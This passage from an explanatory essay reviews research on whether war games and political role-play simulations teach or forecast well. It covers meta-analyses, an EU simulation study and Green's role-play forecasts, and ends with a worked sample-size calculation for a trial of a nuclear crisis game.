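Wouters and colleagues, like Sitzmann, found that games work better alongside other teaching than alone. They suggest that players gain an intuitive understanding they can't put into words until someone makes them discuss it. This indirectly supports the debrief, though neither meta-analysis isolated its effect. The gap between 0.41 and 0.20 is also less certain than it seems, because it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

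Some of the advantage may come from extra teaching time. Sitzmann explains that in some studies both groups got the same lessons, then one group also played a game while the other did nothing more, which made it easy for the game group to do better. War at Sea has the same problem.

The result can even reverse depending on what the comparison group does. Sitzmann found that trainees learned less from games than from alternatives that actively engaged them. Wouters and colleagues found no sign of this. In their analysis, games did worst against lectures and reading. They suspect the number of sessions explains the difference, because nearly all their comparisons with lectures and reading lasted one session, and games used for only one session did poorly against every alternative.

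Elena Novak, an educational technology researcher, raised the same issue about a later analysis of digital games. She told Education Week (2023) that a "traditional approach" could mean almost anything, and that project-based learning would be much harder to beat than a dull recorded lecture. A fair comparison for a war game would be a seminar in which students read the same briefing, debate what to do and write a memo to the president. If the seminar worked as well, a college could run it instead of the game.

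Wouters and colleagues found the largest effect when people played together, but this is weak evidence for war games in which twelve people try to outwit one another. Most of those who played together worked in pairs, and four of the thirteen results, including the two largest, came from one study of a game in which two people helped each other learn English.

Games were not reliably more motivating than ordinary teaching, and Sitzmann reports that a game's entertainment value made no difference to learning. Organisers who collect only enjoyment scores may therefore find out little about what players learned.

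### Role-plays in politics courses

Simulations studied in politics classes are closer to the exercises in the first table, because students play governments and negotiate face to face. The results are mixed. Krain and Lantis found in 2006 that students in a simulation gained about as much factual knowledge as students in lectures. In a 2015 review of the field, Baranowski and Weir counted only objectively measured knowledge, since students can change their attitudes without learning much. They called for more tests before and after play, and more comparison groups.

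In *Do Political Science Simulations Promote Knowledge, Engagement, Skills, and Empathy?*, Clark and Scherpereel (2023) followed that advice in a study of a European Union simulation. Each November, about 150 American undergraduates spend three days in Washington playing European leaders they have researched for weeks. Over four years, students at six universities answered ten true-or-false questions about the EU at the start of the semester and again towards the end.

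| Students | Number | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU course and simulation | 86 | 6.29 | 7.31 | 1.02 |
| EU course only | 35 | 6.11 | 7.34 | 1.23 |
| Simulation only | 18 | 6.61 | 7.33 | 0.72 |
| Neither | 11 | 4.82 | 6.45 | 1.63 |

The simulation's participants improved by about a point, which chance is unlikely to explain. But students who took only the course improved slightly more, and so did the eleven who did neither. Those eleven had started at about the score that guessing would produce. Without these two groups for comparison, the simulation would have looked successful. Eleven students are too few to conclude much, but their gain shows that scores can rise between two tests for reasons unrelated to the simulation.

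After three days of bargaining, students didn't rate themselves as clearly better negotiators either. Their average rose from 3.63 to 3.76 on a five-point scale, while the average for students who only took the course rose from 3.60 to 3.89. These self-ratings may be misleading, since a student who has just lost a hard negotiation could have become more skilled but also more modest when rating that skill.

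Simulations may be better at changing how students see other people. Clark and Scherpereel cite Stover's finding that students who had considered an Arab state too aggressive saw it as less aggressive after playing its prime minister. The students could have come to understand the state better, or they could have come to sympathize with an invented character, as may have happened when Western players of Intelligence Rising played China.

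*Disentangling Perception and Performance* reports more favourable results for simulations. It covers 244 students over three years of an introductory international relations course, in which some sections used simulations and others held debates and discussions. The simulation sections did better on weekly quizzes and the final exam, and both stronger and weaker students benefited. Debates are also active teaching, so this was a demanding comparison. But the study was a natural experiment, so other differences between the sections could explain part of the result.

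Wellington and Faria (1991), in *An Investigation of the Relationship Between Simulation Play, Performance Level and Recency*, ran an experiment with 389 marketing students and found that neither playing a business simulation nor doing well in it was related to exam scores, after allowing for students' general grades. This fits what Frank saw in cadets' "gamer mode", and is a good reason not to use game scores to test learning.

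### Predicting decisions by role-play

Role-play has a better record as a way to predict what people in a conflict will decide. In the method Kesten Green calls simulated interaction, students act out the roles of people in a real conflict, and their decision is used as a forecast. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) compared these forecasts with those of experts in game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice) and those of students who judged what would happen without role-playing.

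| Method, over eight conflicts | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |
| Students using their own judgement | 357 | 32% |
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, reported 60 per cent accuracy across nine conflicts when novices acted out the roles with each other, and argued that just thinking about the roles is not an adequate substitute. People seem to need somebody else to push back. A student imagining a strike can decide that the union will give in, but another student playing the union may refuse.

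The size of the advantage is debatable. One objection was that the choice of conflicts disadvantaged the game theorists. Green responded by adding three conflicts of types that game theory experts preferred, and the overall pattern held. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that Green's first study was instead biased in favour of the game theorists. Armstrong has long promoted role-play as a forecasting method and later wrote with Green, so a replication by sceptics would be more convincing than another exchange between supporters.

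A bigger weakness is that the 105 role-play forecasts covered only eight conflicts, so one or two that happened to suit role-play could have raised the average a lot. Participants in the first study also picked the most likely decision from a list, according to *Role Play Works*, whereas a president in a crisis may do something that nobody has listed. Judging alone is also a fairly weak method to compare role-play with. Green found in related work that forecasters who reasoned from similar past conflicts were right 45 per cent of the time, which narrows role-play's lead considerably.

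Historical examples add little evidence, because it is easy to pick exercises whose predictions came true. *Role Playing* (2020) describes American officers whose role-play suggested that limited bombing of North Vietnam would fail, as it did. But the US Air Force game that Parson described led its director to conclude that selective nuclear strikes would force Soviet concessions, which nobody ever tested.

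#### Why a good forecast is not a lesson

Green's experiments measured whether the students' decisions matched the real ones, not whether the students understood conflict any better afterwards. Of the role-play forecasts, 38 per cent were wrong, so many students acted out an ending that never happened. A researcher can find the most common ending by collecting all the forecasts, but a player in a single session can't tell whether the ending they saw is typical.

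A game can also teach something useful even if it predicts badly. In the invented frigate crisis, students might start a war that real governments would have avoided, but still learn that moving launchers to safety can look like preparing to fire them. The organiser should test that lesson with a different crisis, regardless of whether the first one ended realistically.

Forecasting gets harder when one decision leads to another, as in the AI exercises. If a role-play had a 62 per cent chance of predicting each of five decisions correctly, and the errors were independent, it would get all five right only 9 per cent of the time (0.62⁵). Nobody has shown that role-players can reach even 62 per cent accuracy on AI races or nuclear war between major powers, because there are no real cases to compare with their decisions.

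### Ways to misread a game

People who sign up for a game about nuclear war or AI differ from most people before they play. In the EU study, students who took part only in the simulation started nearly two points ahead of those who did neither. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but only among people willing to play. A trial with volunteers from AI safety groups would still provide little evidence of how a sceptical finance official would respond.

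Organisers usually evaluate their own exercises, as the Intelligence Rising facilitators did. Even an honest organiser who has spent three years on a game will naturally remember the player who said it changed her life and forget the one who paid no attention. Clark and Scherpereel, to their credit, published disappointing results from surveys they helped to run at their own universities, but it is safer not to depend on candour. *Digital Learning Games for Mathematics and Computer Science Education* calls for preregistered trials, in which researchers announce their main measure and analysis before seeing any results. An outsider could also write and mark the test.

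Players may take a dramatic outcome for a likely one. Avin and colleagues say a key virtue of role-play is that it produces rare, high-impact events that ordinary forecasting misses. That is a sensible way to search for dangers, but players spend the afternoon living through an event that the organisers value partly because it is improbable. The problem is worse when the scenario assumes its conclusion, as the AI 2027 exercise assumes fast progress. An organiser could ask players how likely they think the outcome is before and after the game. If their estimates jump after one session, the debrief should examine why.

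The worst result is that a player learns something false and is sure of it. In Sitzmann's meta-analysis, trainees' confidence in their own abilities rose by 20 per cent, while their factual knowledge rose by 11 per cent. Confidence is useful in a job such as serving ice cream, but it could be dangerous in an official who feels ready for a nuclear crisis after beating three colleagues in a game decided partly by dice.

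Tests rarely catch such mistakes, because they cover what the game was meant to teach. A better test would include questions about what the game misrepresents. SIGNAL's weapons never fail, so its players could estimate how reliable real nuclear weapons are. Able Archer players could estimate how likely it was that either side would start a war in 1983. Players would also rate how sure they were of each answer, to show whether the game had harmed their understanding by making them more certain and less accurate.

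Avin and colleagues add a simple safeguard to their debrief by asking players which rulings they disagreed with. A player who thinks China would never have agreed to inspections can tell the group before everyone leaves believing that it would.

### Worked example: a trial of a crisis game

Suppose several universities want to know whether a three-hour nuclear crisis game teaches more than a three-hour seminar on the same material. Researchers recruit students who are willing to do either and randomly assign them to one. Both groups get the same briefing and end with a discussion. Six weeks later, the students read about an unfamiliar crisis and explain what each side might be thinking. The markers don't know which students played the game.

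The researchers want to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, close to the average that Wouters and colleagues found. They want 80 per cent power, meaning that if the difference is real, they have four chances in five of finding a statistically significant result. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The DEFCON study had about 70 people in each group, so it had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.47 standard deviations or larger.

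This formula treats each student as independent evidence, but people who play together share a facilitator, a set of opponents and an ending. If one game collapses into an argument about the rules, all twelve players will probably learn less. Something like this may have happened to the EU simulation in 2018, when students' interest in the EU suffered enough to distort the combined results for all four years.

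Suppose scores within a game correlate at 0.1, which means that a tenth of the variation in scores is between games rather than between players in the same game. With 12 players per game, the researchers have to multiply their numbers by:

1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1

They now need 368 people in each group instead of 175. At twelve people per game, that means 31 games and 31 seminars of the same size, or 744 students in total. Each game provides about as much information as six unconnected people. A megagame with thirty players still counts as one game.

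If the game and the seminar were equally good, researchers who analysed the students as if they were independent would still find a statistically significant difference about 18 per cent of the time, rather than the intended 5 per cent.

| If the researchers assume | People per group | Games per group |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of 0.3, no correlation within games | 175 | 15 |
| Effect of 0.3, correlation of 0.1 | 368 | 31 |
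| Effect of 0.3, correlation of 0.2 | 560 | 47 |
| Effect of 0.1, correlation of 0.1 | 3,297 | 275 |

The last row uses the average effect of a single session in the meta-analysis. Detecting it would take 275 games, more than any university is likely to run. The researchers could reduce the required numbers by also testing students beforehand and adjusting for those scores. If the scores before and after correlated at 0.7, this would cut the numbers roughly in half. Giving students several sessions might also help by making the effect larger.

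Thirty-one games is a lot for one lecturer but not for the larger programmes. Intelligence Rising's facilitators ran 43 in under four years, and RAND has run hundreds of its AI sessions. Each facilitator in the trial should lead both games and seminars, so that one gifted teacher doesn't skew the result.

If the students who had played scored 3 points higher on average, on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the confidence interval would run from about 0.9 to 5.1 points, and the universities could be fairly sure that the game had helped. If they scored only 1 point higher, the interval would run from about −1.1 to 3.1. The game might then be slightly better or slightly worse than the seminar, and the universities could reasonably choose whichever was cheaper to run.
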